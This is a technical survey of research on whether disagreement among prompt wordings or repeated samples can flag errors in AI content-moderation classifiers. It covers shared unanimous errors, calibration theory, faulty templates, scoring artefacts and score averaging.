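Weng and colleagues tested 14 pairs of model and benchmark. In seven of them, the disagreement rate among the 15 prompts was 0.000 for the least variable tenth of inputs. Because that figure is rounded, one prompt could have produced a different label on at most three inputs per pair, so the prompts were essentially unanimous. Yet 15% to 30% of these labels were wrong, depending on the pair, or about 420 of some 2,200 in total.

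Independent errors could not produce these numbers. Even if every prompt mislabelled half of all inputs, 15 independent prompts would all be wrong on only one input in 32,768. HoliSafe-Bench has an eighth that many inputs, yet Gemma's prompts were unanimously wrong on about 119 of them in the least variable tenth alone.

When all the scores for an input lie on the same side of 0.5, their mean does too, so averaging does not change its label. An operator who used the variance rule to publish only the most stable 10% of decisions would still have got 15% to 30% of them wrong.

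The shared weights may not be the only cause. Some pictures would also mislead several people judging independently, and some may be mislabeled in the benchmark. The published rates do not separate these causes.

### When disagreement equals error

Disagreement between neural networks can sometimes be used to estimate their error rate without any true labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, with different random starting weights or a different order of training images, and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If each network has an error rate of ε, the disagreement rate could be anything from 0, when the two make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to ε. In one test on CIFAR-10, networks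 that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of networks is calibrated. Take all the inputs for which a share q of the networks choose "unsafe". Calibration means that a share q of those inputs really are unsafe. Two networks drawn at random disagree when one chooses "unsafe" and the other "safe", which has a probability of

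q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The error rate of a random network is also 2q(1 − q). A share q of the inputs are unsafe, and a share 1 − q of the networks mislabel each of them. The other 1 − q are safe, and a share q of the networks mislabel each of those. The equality holds for every q, so it holds for the whole dataset. The quantity 2q(1 − q) is also twice the variance of the networks' labels.

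The equality is between averages, so it does not show which inputs are misclassified. Suppose 80% of the networks call each of 100 pictures unsafe, and 80 of them are actually unsafe. Disagreement and average error are both 32%, but the error rate is 20% on each unsafe picture and 80% on each safe one. Disagreement is the same on all 100 pictures, so it can't help find the 20 safe ones that the majority mislabels.

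The experiments used separately trained networks, but the theorem allows any source of variation, so it would cover a prompt pool that met the calibration condition. That condition rules out shared errors because it requires every input with q = 1 to be unsafe. The prompts in the safety study made unanimous mistakes, so they don't meet it. In the most variable tenth of inputs, two randomly chosen prompts disagree about as often as a single prompt is wrong, but nearly even splits would produce that result whether or not the condition held.

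The equality can hold even when networks share some training. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks with the same kind of ImageNet pretraining, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They expected these networks to rely on similar features and rarely disagree. The equality still held approximately, except when networks trained on photographs labelled cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches labelled photographs. However, each network was also trained further on its own, whereas changing the template leaves the weights unchanged.

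Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Measuring error through disagreement needs no labels, but checking that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data does, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The limitation would not matter much if calibration could be assumed, so Kirsch and Gal tested an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on images from a different source. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory does not explain.

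Kirsch and Gal also show that the "disagreement" in the theorem is the error rate that a classifier's own probabilities predict, so the result also applies to a single prompt. If a classifier using one prompt gives a picture a score of 0.97, two labels drawn at random from that score would differ 5.8% of the time. This figure is too low if the score is overconfident. Disagreement among prompts can underestimate error for the same reason.

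### Moderation errors that survive a paraphrase

In text moderation, too, models tend to make the same type of error when the prompt is reworded. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu then paraphrased the instruction for four of the models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the more common type of error stayed the same.

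This result concerns error rates, and a paraphrase could keep the rate similar while moving the errors to different items. But high rates force some overlap. If one wording is wrong on a share a of the items and another on a share b, both are wrong on at least a + b − 1. Applied to Hu's published rates, this gives the following minimums:

| Model and benchmark | Error | Original wording | Paraphrase | Wrong under both, at least |
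|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ethics | Benign items flagged | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | Benign items flagged | 97% | 49% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | Harmful items missed | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | Benign items flagged | 68% | 45% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Ethics | Harmful items missed | 47% | 51% | 0% |

Almost all of Llama's errors on the Ethics benchmark, which tests everyday moral judgements, occur under both wordings. Based on the error rates alone, Qwen's errors could overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

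Whether prompts share an error also depends on how the prompts in the pool differ. Hu had models answer A to flag an item and B to pass it, and the paraphrased prompt kept those letters. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's misses on Ethics fell from 80% to 2%, and its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. If the pool had contained only paraphrases with the original letters, many of the original misses would have looked stable, although they depended on an arbitrary choice of letter.

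Some unanimous "errors" may be correct answers to items that the benchmark mislabeled. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks to check the labels. On Aegis, the two models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but with the benchmark's labels at only 0.68 and 0.61. Either some of the labels are wrong or two models from different companies made the same mistakes. On the other five benchmarks, both models agreed closely with the labels. If the labels in the vision-language study contain similar mistakes, its rate of unanimous errors is somewhat too high.

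### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The largest study of agreement, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), sampled answers repeatedly without rewording the prompt. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant sampled 50 answers per question, took the most common one and recorded its share of the 50 as the agreement.

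Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompting method and question set, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. They were higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. A likely reason is that wrong votes on AIME can spread across a thousand numbers, so few land on the same one, while GPQA offers only three wrong options. A two-label classifier has only one wrong label, so all wrong votes on an input go to the same label.

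The GPQA results show how agreement can saturate. The last column gives the share of each model's errors made with at least 80% agreement, calculated from Ding's rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Error rate on those questions | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
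| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

The full GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than the mini version but was no more accurate. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all its answers, so high agreement barely indicated that an answer was right. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but does not test this explanation.

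Each agreement score comes from random sampling with the wording held fixed, so these figures do not measure prompt variance. An error that persists across 50 samples might still change under a paraphrase. The models were also given hard questions to solve rather than inputs to sort into fixed categories, and the GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025.

Comparing participants comes closer to testing the effect of rewording, because they wrote their own prompts. Ding counted an error as confident if agreement was at least 80% and no more than 30% of the answers were correct. For GPT-4.1, 50% of the GPQA questions produced a confident error for at least one participant, and 28% did so for every participant who tried them. An average of 2.5 participants tested each question with each model and method, so "every participant" often means two or three people, and a question tested by only one person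 would count in both figures. Still, many confident errors recurred under prompts from different people.

Changing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. On 48 questions, Ding sampled answers under the original order and two random ones. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer under all three orders on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. Part of the agreement under a fixed order therefore came from the position of the options.

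Ding also ran a small exploratory check on three newer Claude models, which reason internally before answering, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, so agreement was again less informative for the more consistent model. Forty-eight questions are too few to establish a trend among reasoning models.

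### Whether larger models make more shared errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how the frequency of self-consistent errors changes with model size. They call a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors could not be detected by comparing sampled answers.

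The study then tested several error signals on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It paired each type of error with correct answers and measured AUROC:

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
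| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. A self-consistent error has about the lowest possible entropy, so at best its entropy matches that of the correct answers. The decline of the other signals is more informative, because the definition does not require it. Token probabilities detected these errors little better than chance, which suggests that an operator who used them instead of agreement would still miss most shared errors. Trained classifiers did better, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

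The second model helped because it made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found more overlap between companies' models. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each wrong option. The two results are not directly comparable, because Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from, whereas Tan and colleagues started from all the consistent errors of one model and compared free-text answers. Neither result supports treating two models as fully independent judges.

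### A study in which disagreement found most errors

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more useful signal. The study gave 130 tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five answers to each. The tasks were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint on the output, such as writing a sentence without digits. The five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of task and model. The majority answer was wrong in 40 of those 421 (9.5%) and in 61 of the other 99 (61.6%). Abstaining whenever the answers differed would cut the error rate from 19.4% to 9.5% and leave 81% of the tasks answered.

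Agreement halved the error rate here, whereas for GPT-4.1 on GPQA it made almost no difference. The tasks were easier, so unanimous answers were more often right. Part of the reduction also comes from how the study scored the constraint tasks. A program checked whether each output met the constraint, and the study recorded the result as the "answer" and also used it to determine whether the output was correct. An operator who had the program could therefore reject faulty outputs directly.

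The AUROC was 0.96 on the constraint tasks but only 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on the mathematics problems. The published accuracies imply 30 errors on the constraint tasks and 71 on the other two types. If the AUROC of 0.96 covers all four models together, at most two of those 30 errors can have been unanimous. At least 38 of the 40 unanimous errors must then have come from the other two types. The signal was still useful there, but it would have missed more than half of the errors because all five samples agreed on them.

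### Ties at full agreement

Shared errors also limit the choice of threshold. Arana and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the five answers. The entropy is zero when all five agree, and the next possible value is 0.50, when four agree and one differs. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 therefore withholds the same 99 answers and leaves the same 9.5% error rate. Raising the threshold to 0.6 accepts the four-to-one splits, slightly more than half of which were wrong.

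Once the classifier answers only the inputs on which all the prompts agree, lowering the threshold can't reduce the error rate any further. Suppose the prompts all agree on a share t of the inputs, and a share e_t of those answers are wrong. To answer fewer than t of the inputs, the operator has to choose among those with full agreement by some other criterion. If the choice is random, the error rate stays at e_t on average. In this study, an operator could not reach an error rate of 5% by demanding more agreement, even by answering only a tenth of the tasks.

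Adding samples or prompts breaks a tie in variance only when one of them gives a different answer. This can reveal errors that a small pool missed by chance, but an error that appears under every wording used still has the same variance as a unanimous correct answer. The problem grows as a model becomes more consistent, because it gives the same answer under every prompt for more of its inputs.

With five samples and two labels, agreement sorts the items into only three groups, but label probabilities can break the ties within each group. Hu compared agreement with the model's probability for its chosen label, and the probability had the lower AURC for all six models. For Qwen2.5 32B, the AURC was 0.048 with the probability and 0.115 with agreement. But a finer ranking helps only if the confident labels are mostly right. Withholding the least confident half of the items reduced Qwen2.5 32B's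 error rate from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo missed most harmful items, and its error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

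## Variation that comes from the prompts and not the input

Prompt variance can also be high on pictures that the filter classifies correctly. A rule that abstains on high variance then sends correct decisions to the reviewer, which leaves less of the review budget for mistakes. This happens when the prompts themselves make the scores differ, for instance because some leave the task unclear or one is faulty. A developer can fix a faulty prompt, unlike a hard picture.

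### Prompts that leave the task unclear

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing a prompt. A minimal prompt gives the text followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "My feedback to the film is", and the classifier compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. An instruction prompt states the task and lists the labels. The study tested ten prompts of each kind on three classification datasets (sentiment, news topics and emotions) and four sets of multiple-choice questions. It used five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in its base form and after further training to follow instructions.

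On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% between minimal prompts and by only 2% to 3% on average between instruction prompts. Clear instructions removed most of this variation but raised average accuracy by only about 3%.

Instructions did not always help. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, minimal prompts did better. With Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B, instructions sometimes lowered accuracy on all three classification tasks, and in several cases they also made the results vary more. This happened mostly with base models, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models may handle longer instructions badly. Adding two labelled examples per label to the prompt helped most consistently, especially with instruction-trained models. Correcting for label bias helped almost as much in some cases, but for Llama 3.1 8B on AG News it was 8% worse than adding examples.

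Prompt variance can be high even when prompts have similar accuracy, because they can be wrong about different questions. A spread in accuracy of 2% to 3% therefore does not show that individual predictions are stable. But if one prompt is 25 percentage points more accurate than another, the two must give different answers to at least a quarter of the questions.

Unclear instructions of this kind also cannot explain the wide variation in scores in the vision-language safety study, because all 15 of Weng and colleagues' templates state the task and name both labels. But none of the templates defines "unsafe", so different wordings may lead the model to apply different standards to, for example, a photograph of a hunting knife. A sentence saying whether pictures of weapons are allowed might remove much of the disagreement, as an added definition did for the Hindenburg question, but Weng and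 colleagues did not test this.

### Scores that do not match the answer

Some variation arises when the developer turns the model's output into a score. Pecher and colleagues found that, with minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the label words probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. Suppose the most likely next words after "My feedback to the film is" are "that" and "very", while "positive" has a probability of 0.00003 and "negative" 0.00001. If only the two labels are counted, "positive" gets a score of 0.75. A small change in the prompt's wording can reverse the ratio and lower that score to 0.25, even though the model would almost never produce either word.

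A developer can detect this problem without labelled data by checking the total probability the model assigns to the labels. In the same study, prompts with a higher total were more accurate, with correlations of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B.

The Qwen models in the safety study would have passed this check, but Llama 3.2 would have been flagged on HoliSafe-Bench, where the two labels held only 59% of the probability. For Llama 3.2 on that benchmark, Weng and colleagues found that the spread within the two labels and the spread over the whole vocabulary ranked inputs almost independently (correlation 0.11). Abstaining on high variance would therefore exclude largely different pictures depending on how the scores were computed.

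Even when a model assigns substantial probability to the labels, its most likely first token may not match the answer it goes on to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers originally relied on token probabilities because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models write usable answers, but they may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer.

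Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option with the most likely first token to the written choice in six Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two differed in 51% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 13% for Llama 2 70B and 9% for Mixtral. The researchers also asked 414 survey questions about public issues ten times each, with the options in a different order each time, and computed the entropy of the ten answers. Under the loosest instruction, the entropy for Llama 2 7B was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for written answers. A stricter instruction, to start the answer with a single letter, narrowed the gap to 0.85 against 0.44. Written answers were more consistent in every model except Mixtral.

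Part of that consistency probably comes from refusals. Llama 2 7B declined about half of the survey questions, and a model that declines a question under every order looks perfectly consistent. A content filter could look consistent for the same reason if the model refuses to discuss the most disturbing pictures.

The study also shows that a detail of one template can shift the scores for every input. One of its four instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C". With that instruction, first-token scoring chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. Including this template in a pool with others would add variation to almost every question, easy or hard.

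### Whether sensitivity is mostly an artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid scoring creates much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 templates. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compared the probabilities of the options. In the alternative, the model wrote an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it was half a point.

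The scoring had to accept a correct answer in whatever form the model wrote it, but it did not need a judge to do so. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter when labels are read from text. Simple string matching identified the model's choice in only 55% of survey answers, whereas a small model trained on 1,000 annotated answers identified it in 99%.

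But individual answers in the paper's data were less stable than the averages. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For Gemma 2, the model whose average accuracy barely moved, correctness changed with the template on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions (seven of the 50). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed on 48%. Average accuracy can stay the same despite these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

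Hua and colleagues asked whether benchmarks rank models reliably, which depends on averages, while abstention depends on the results for each input. Their finding is a good reason to distrust large variance measured with rigid scoring, but it does not show that variance disappears when the scoring is sound.

### Prompts that ask different questions

Variation is also misleading if the pool contains prompts with different meanings. An operator might use both "Is this review positive?" and "Would the user recommend this?" to find satisfied customers. If a reviewer loves a camera but advises readers to wait for next year's model, the correct answers are yes and no, and a model that gets both right will show high prompt variance. Abstaining would withhold a correct answer to whichever question the operator meant to ask.

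Such differences are easy to overlook. In Pecher and colleagues' study, one minimal prompt for emotions begins "Reading this, one might feel" and another begins "The underlying emotion seems to be". If someone describes the shame of having stolen from a friend, the underlying emotion is shame, but a reader might feel anger. Similarly, one film-review prompt asks for feedback on the film and another asks for an emotional reaction, and the answers can differ when a critic praises a harrowing film.

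*Same Question, Different Answers* describes a procedure for checking that paraphrases keep their meaning:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites the question, following a hint about structure (such as reordering the clauses) or tone (such as formal or casual).
2. A filter removes rewrites that share 80% or more of their words with the original, since these barely test anything.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether the rewrite asks for exactly the same thing.
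4. A separate model checks that the original implies the rewrite and the rewrite implies the original.

Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

The study tested 13 models on the surviving paraphrases, with no randomness in their answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but models gave conflicting answers within up to 47.55% of the sets of paraphrases. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, had this highest rate on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 15% on the same problems.

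Abstaining on any conflict would withhold those 15% of GPT-4.1's answers. The model's majority answer was wrong on 6.4% of the problems, so at least 57% of the withheld answers would be correct.

Some of these conflicts may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. On GSM8K, the human checkers agreed with the procedure on 92.4% of pairs, and each problem had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If the other 7.6% were faulty and spread randomly across the sets, nearly half of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. A count of sets with any conflict is therefore very sensitive to small flaws in the checking.

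The study also reports a more robust measure, the share of problems on which the majority answer differs from the answer to the original wording. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, this share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but rose slightly for Qwen3 0.6B, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Loose paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the mismatches in the two stronger models, but not for the much higher rate in Qwen3 0.6B. Answers still vary across checked paraphrases, at least on open-ended questions.

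A classifier's developer has an easier job because the templates stay the same for every input, and checking 15 templates by hand takes less work than checking thousands of paraphrased questions. The developer still has to check the templates on borderline inputs, because two templates that seem equivalent on an ordinary review can produce different labels when a reviewer loves a camera but doesn't recommend it.

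### One bad template

A single faulty template can change which inputs have the highest variance. To see how, write the logit difference for picture i under template k as

z_ik = a_i + b_k + r_ik

where a_i is the evidence from the picture, b_k is a shift that the template applies to every picture, and r_ik is whatever remains. Only r_ik depends on how this particular picture interacts with the wording. The shift b_k carries no information about the picture, but it still adds to the variance, and the softmax makes it add more for some pictures than for others.

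Suppose the picture filter uses five templates, and the fifth shifts the logit difference by −4. It then labels a picture unsafe only if the other templates would on average score it at 0.98 or above. The operator publishes the label from the first template and uses the rest only to decide when to abstain. There are 1,000 pictures:

| Pictures | Wrong labels | Scores from the four sound templates | Score from the fifth | Standard deviation, five templates | Standard deviation, four templates |
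|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 plainly unsafe | 10 | All at 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100 disputed | 40 | Two at 0.73, two at 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 700 apparently safe | 70 | All at 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0 |

With all five templates, the plainly unsafe pictures have the highest variance. If the operator can withhold 100 pictures, they all come from this group, and on average only five have wrong labels. Abstaining therefore raises the error rate on the published decisions from 12.0% to 12.8%. Without the fifth template, the operator withholds the 100 disputed pictures, 40 of which have wrong labels, and the error rate falls to 8.9%.

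The disagreement rate and the entropy of the mean would both have worked better in this example, because they rank the disputed pictures first even with all five templates. The disagreement rate counts the fifth template as one vote, however extreme its score. The entropy of the mean is higher for the disputed pictures because their average score is 0.40, which is closer to 0.5 than the 0.73 average for the plainly unsafe ones.

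If the only fault is a constant shift, the developer can correct it without labels by subtracting each template's average logit difference over a batch of pictures. Weng and colleagues tried a version of this that also equalises the spread of each template's logits, but they tested only whether it improved the averaged score, not whether it improved abstention. They compared 13 ways of combining the scores. The plain average had the lowest NLL on 12 of the 14 pairs, and the adjusted version did not have the lowest on any.

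In their study, the template that begins "Binary safety decision required" had an AUROC below 0.5 with Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma. With Gemma it mislabelled 52% of the training pictures, compared with 29% for a typical template. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the pictures, so no shift could repair this template, and the only remedy is to drop it.

The published rates give a rough idea of how much such a template can raise the variance. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the bad template was wrong on 59% of the training pictures and a typical one on 31%, so at least 28% of the pictures were mislabelled by the bad template but not by the typical one. The bad template's scores were on average 0.27 away from 0.5. If it scores a picture at 0.23 and the other 14 templates score it at 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.18, compared with the model's average of 0.24 on the UnsafeBench test pictures.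 One template can therefore produce a large part of the typical variance on a picture that the others agree about. It can't explain the link between variance and mistakes, however, because that link also held within the two families of prompts that did not include it.

A template may fail on one dataset and work on another. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) compared four prompts on models up to GPT-5.2. Prompts that asked for the answer in ordinary words did better on average than prompts that asked for abbreviated symbols, and one of the longer prompts did especially badly on one collection of arguments. Developers therefore need to test each template on their own data, using error rate or AUROC, before they add it to the pool. NLL is a poor measure for this, since the bad template scored better on it in the safety study. Dropping a template just because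 it disagrees with the rest would be a mistake, because the signal relies on that disagreement and the dissenting template may be the correct one.

### Abstention that depends on the wording

A developer can let the model abstain by adding "Unknown" to the list of labels instead of setting a threshold on prompt variance or confidence. The prompt's wording then directly affects which inputs get an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using two sets of logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". The revised paper covers newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

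When given an "Unknown" option, these three models chose it on 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options.

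The fall in accuracy overstates the harm because it counts every abstention as a wrong answer. The error rate among answered questions, calculated from the published rates, fell from about 21% to 9%. The models were therefore abstaining on harder questions than average, as a useful abstention rule should. But the operator can't control the coverage. The models declined 15% to 69% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset, and they could answer about two thirds of the declined questions correctly. In a prompt pool, including an "Unknown" option in only some templates would add variation, so every template should offer the same labels.

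Thresholds on confidence also depend on the prompt's wording. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) studied six methods for deciding whether a model knows an answer or should abstain, including setting a threshold on the answer's probability, asking the model how confident it was, and asking whether it needed more information. The researchers varied the prompts in ways that should not affect what the model knows, such as adding spaces or typing errors, shuffling the answer options, or adding one worked example.

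In a test of Mistral 7B on MMLU questions with the probability threshold, 64% of all the questions withheld before or after the change were withheld both times when the change was extra spaces, but only 28% were when it was a new order of options. For the method that asks the model whether it needs more information, the overlap was just 2% when the worked example was added. The example answered that question with "No", and the model probably copied it.

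Shuffling the options also changed many answers. Mistral 7B kept the same answer on only 66% of the questions that the probability threshold accepted under both orders. Some changes in abstention may therefore be reasonable, since a different answer can deserve a different level of confidence.

The six methods also disagreed with one another. In the most extreme case, two methods using the same model and prompt made the same decision on only 7% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement largely to very different rates of abstention. A method that abstains on nearly every question will rarely agree with one that abstains on almost none, even if both rank the questions in the same order. Setting every method to the same coverage would remove that source of disagreement and show how much their rankings differ.

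## Averaging, calibrating and combining signals

Abstaining when the variance is high is only one use for the 15 scores that a picture receives. The developer could also average them into a better prediction. With labelled examples, the developer could instead correct a single template's scores and stop running the other 14, or train a separate model to predict which labels are wrong. Whether to use prompt variance therefore depends on how it compares with these alternatives for the same amount of computation.

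### What averaging guarantees

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the mean score's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of the individual templates. If q_1, …, q_K are the probabilities that the K templates give to the true label, then

−ln[(q_1 + … + q_K) / K] ≤ −[ln q_1 + … + ln q_K] / K

because the curve of −ln bends upwards. Take the picture that nine templates score at 0.95 and six at 0.05. If it is unsafe, the templates' NLLs average 1.23 and the mean score's NLL is 0.53. If it is safe, the figures are 1.82 and 0.89. The two sides are equal when all the templates give the same score, so averaging does nothing for a safe picture that every template scores at 0.97.

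The inequality compares the mean score only with an average template, but in experiments the mean usually beat the best template too. Across the 14 pairs of model and benchmark that Weng and colleagues tested, the NLL was 1.59 for an average template, 1.01 for the best template on each pair and 0.68 for the mean score. The mean had a lower NLL than the best template on 13 pairs, even though the researchers used the test labels to choose that template. The exception was the largest Qwen model on HoliSafe-Bench, where the best template reached 0.67 and the mean 0.86.

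Averaging does not guarantee a lower ECE. It pulls scores towards the middle wherever the templates disagree, which improves calibration if they are overconfident but worsens it otherwise. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* describes a similar problem in neural networks, where two techniques that each improve calibration can worsen it when combined. In the safety study, the mean had a lower ECE than the best template on 10 of 14 pairs. For MiniCPM and the largest Qwen model on UnsafeBench, the template with the lowest training NLL already had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.10, and averaging raised it to 0.12.

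Averaging also did little to improve the separation of unsafe pictures from safe ones. The mean had a higher AUROC than the median template on only nine of 14 pairs. Most of the gain in NLL therefore seems to come from less extreme scores rather than a better ordering of the pictures.

### How many templates to average

To find out how many templates need to be averaged, Weng and colleagues evaluated every subset of several sizes. The table gives the NLL of subsets at three points in the distribution, averaged over the 14 pairs.

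| Templates averaged | Best tenth of subsets, at most | Median subset | Worst tenth of subsets, at least | Share of the full gain at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 2.07 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 76% |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 100% |

Three templates thus give most of the improvement with a fifth of the computation. Depending on which three are chosen, though, they can do slightly better than all 15 or have nearly twice the NLL.

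The sudden improvement between seven and ten templates suggests that, for many models, a single template accounts for much of the improvement. A random set of seven includes any particular template 47% of the time, and a random set of ten includes it 67% of the time, so the median subset would lack that template at seven and include it at ten. The published figures don't show which template it is, but it may be one that rarely gives extreme scores and so keeps the average away from 0 and 1.

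### The average against a constant

Beating overconfident templates is a weak test of the mean score, because on all 14 pairs of model and benchmark, the template with the median NLL did worse than giving every picture a score of 0.5. A stronger baseline is a constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe pictures in the UnsafeBench training data. On the UnsafeBench test pictures, this constant had an NLL of 0.666, and the mean score improved on it for six of the seven models, with an average NLL of 0.624. On HoliSafe-Bench, the mean score improved on the constant for only two models, and its average NLL was 0.743, compared with 0.685 for the constant. The constant did better there even though it was computed from UnsafeBench labels, which the mean score did not use.

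A constant can't replace the filter, but the comparison shows that an operator should not read the averaged scores as probabilities or apply Chow's rule to them with fixed cut-offs.

### One calibrated template or a calibrated average

Labelled examples allow a developer to fit a correction to the scores. Weng and colleagues tried three kinds. Platt scaling takes the logit difference z behind a score and replaces the score with

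1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

where a makes the scores more or less extreme and b shifts them all towards one label. Temperature scaling is the same formula with b fixed at zero. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

The researchers chose the template and correction together from 60 candidates, pairing each of the 15 templates with each of three corrections and with no correction. They compared the candidates by five-fold cross-validation on the 8,109 UnsafeBench training pictures. They picked the one with the lowest NLL, refitted it on all the training pictures and applied it unchanged to both test sets. They used the same procedure to correct the mean score.

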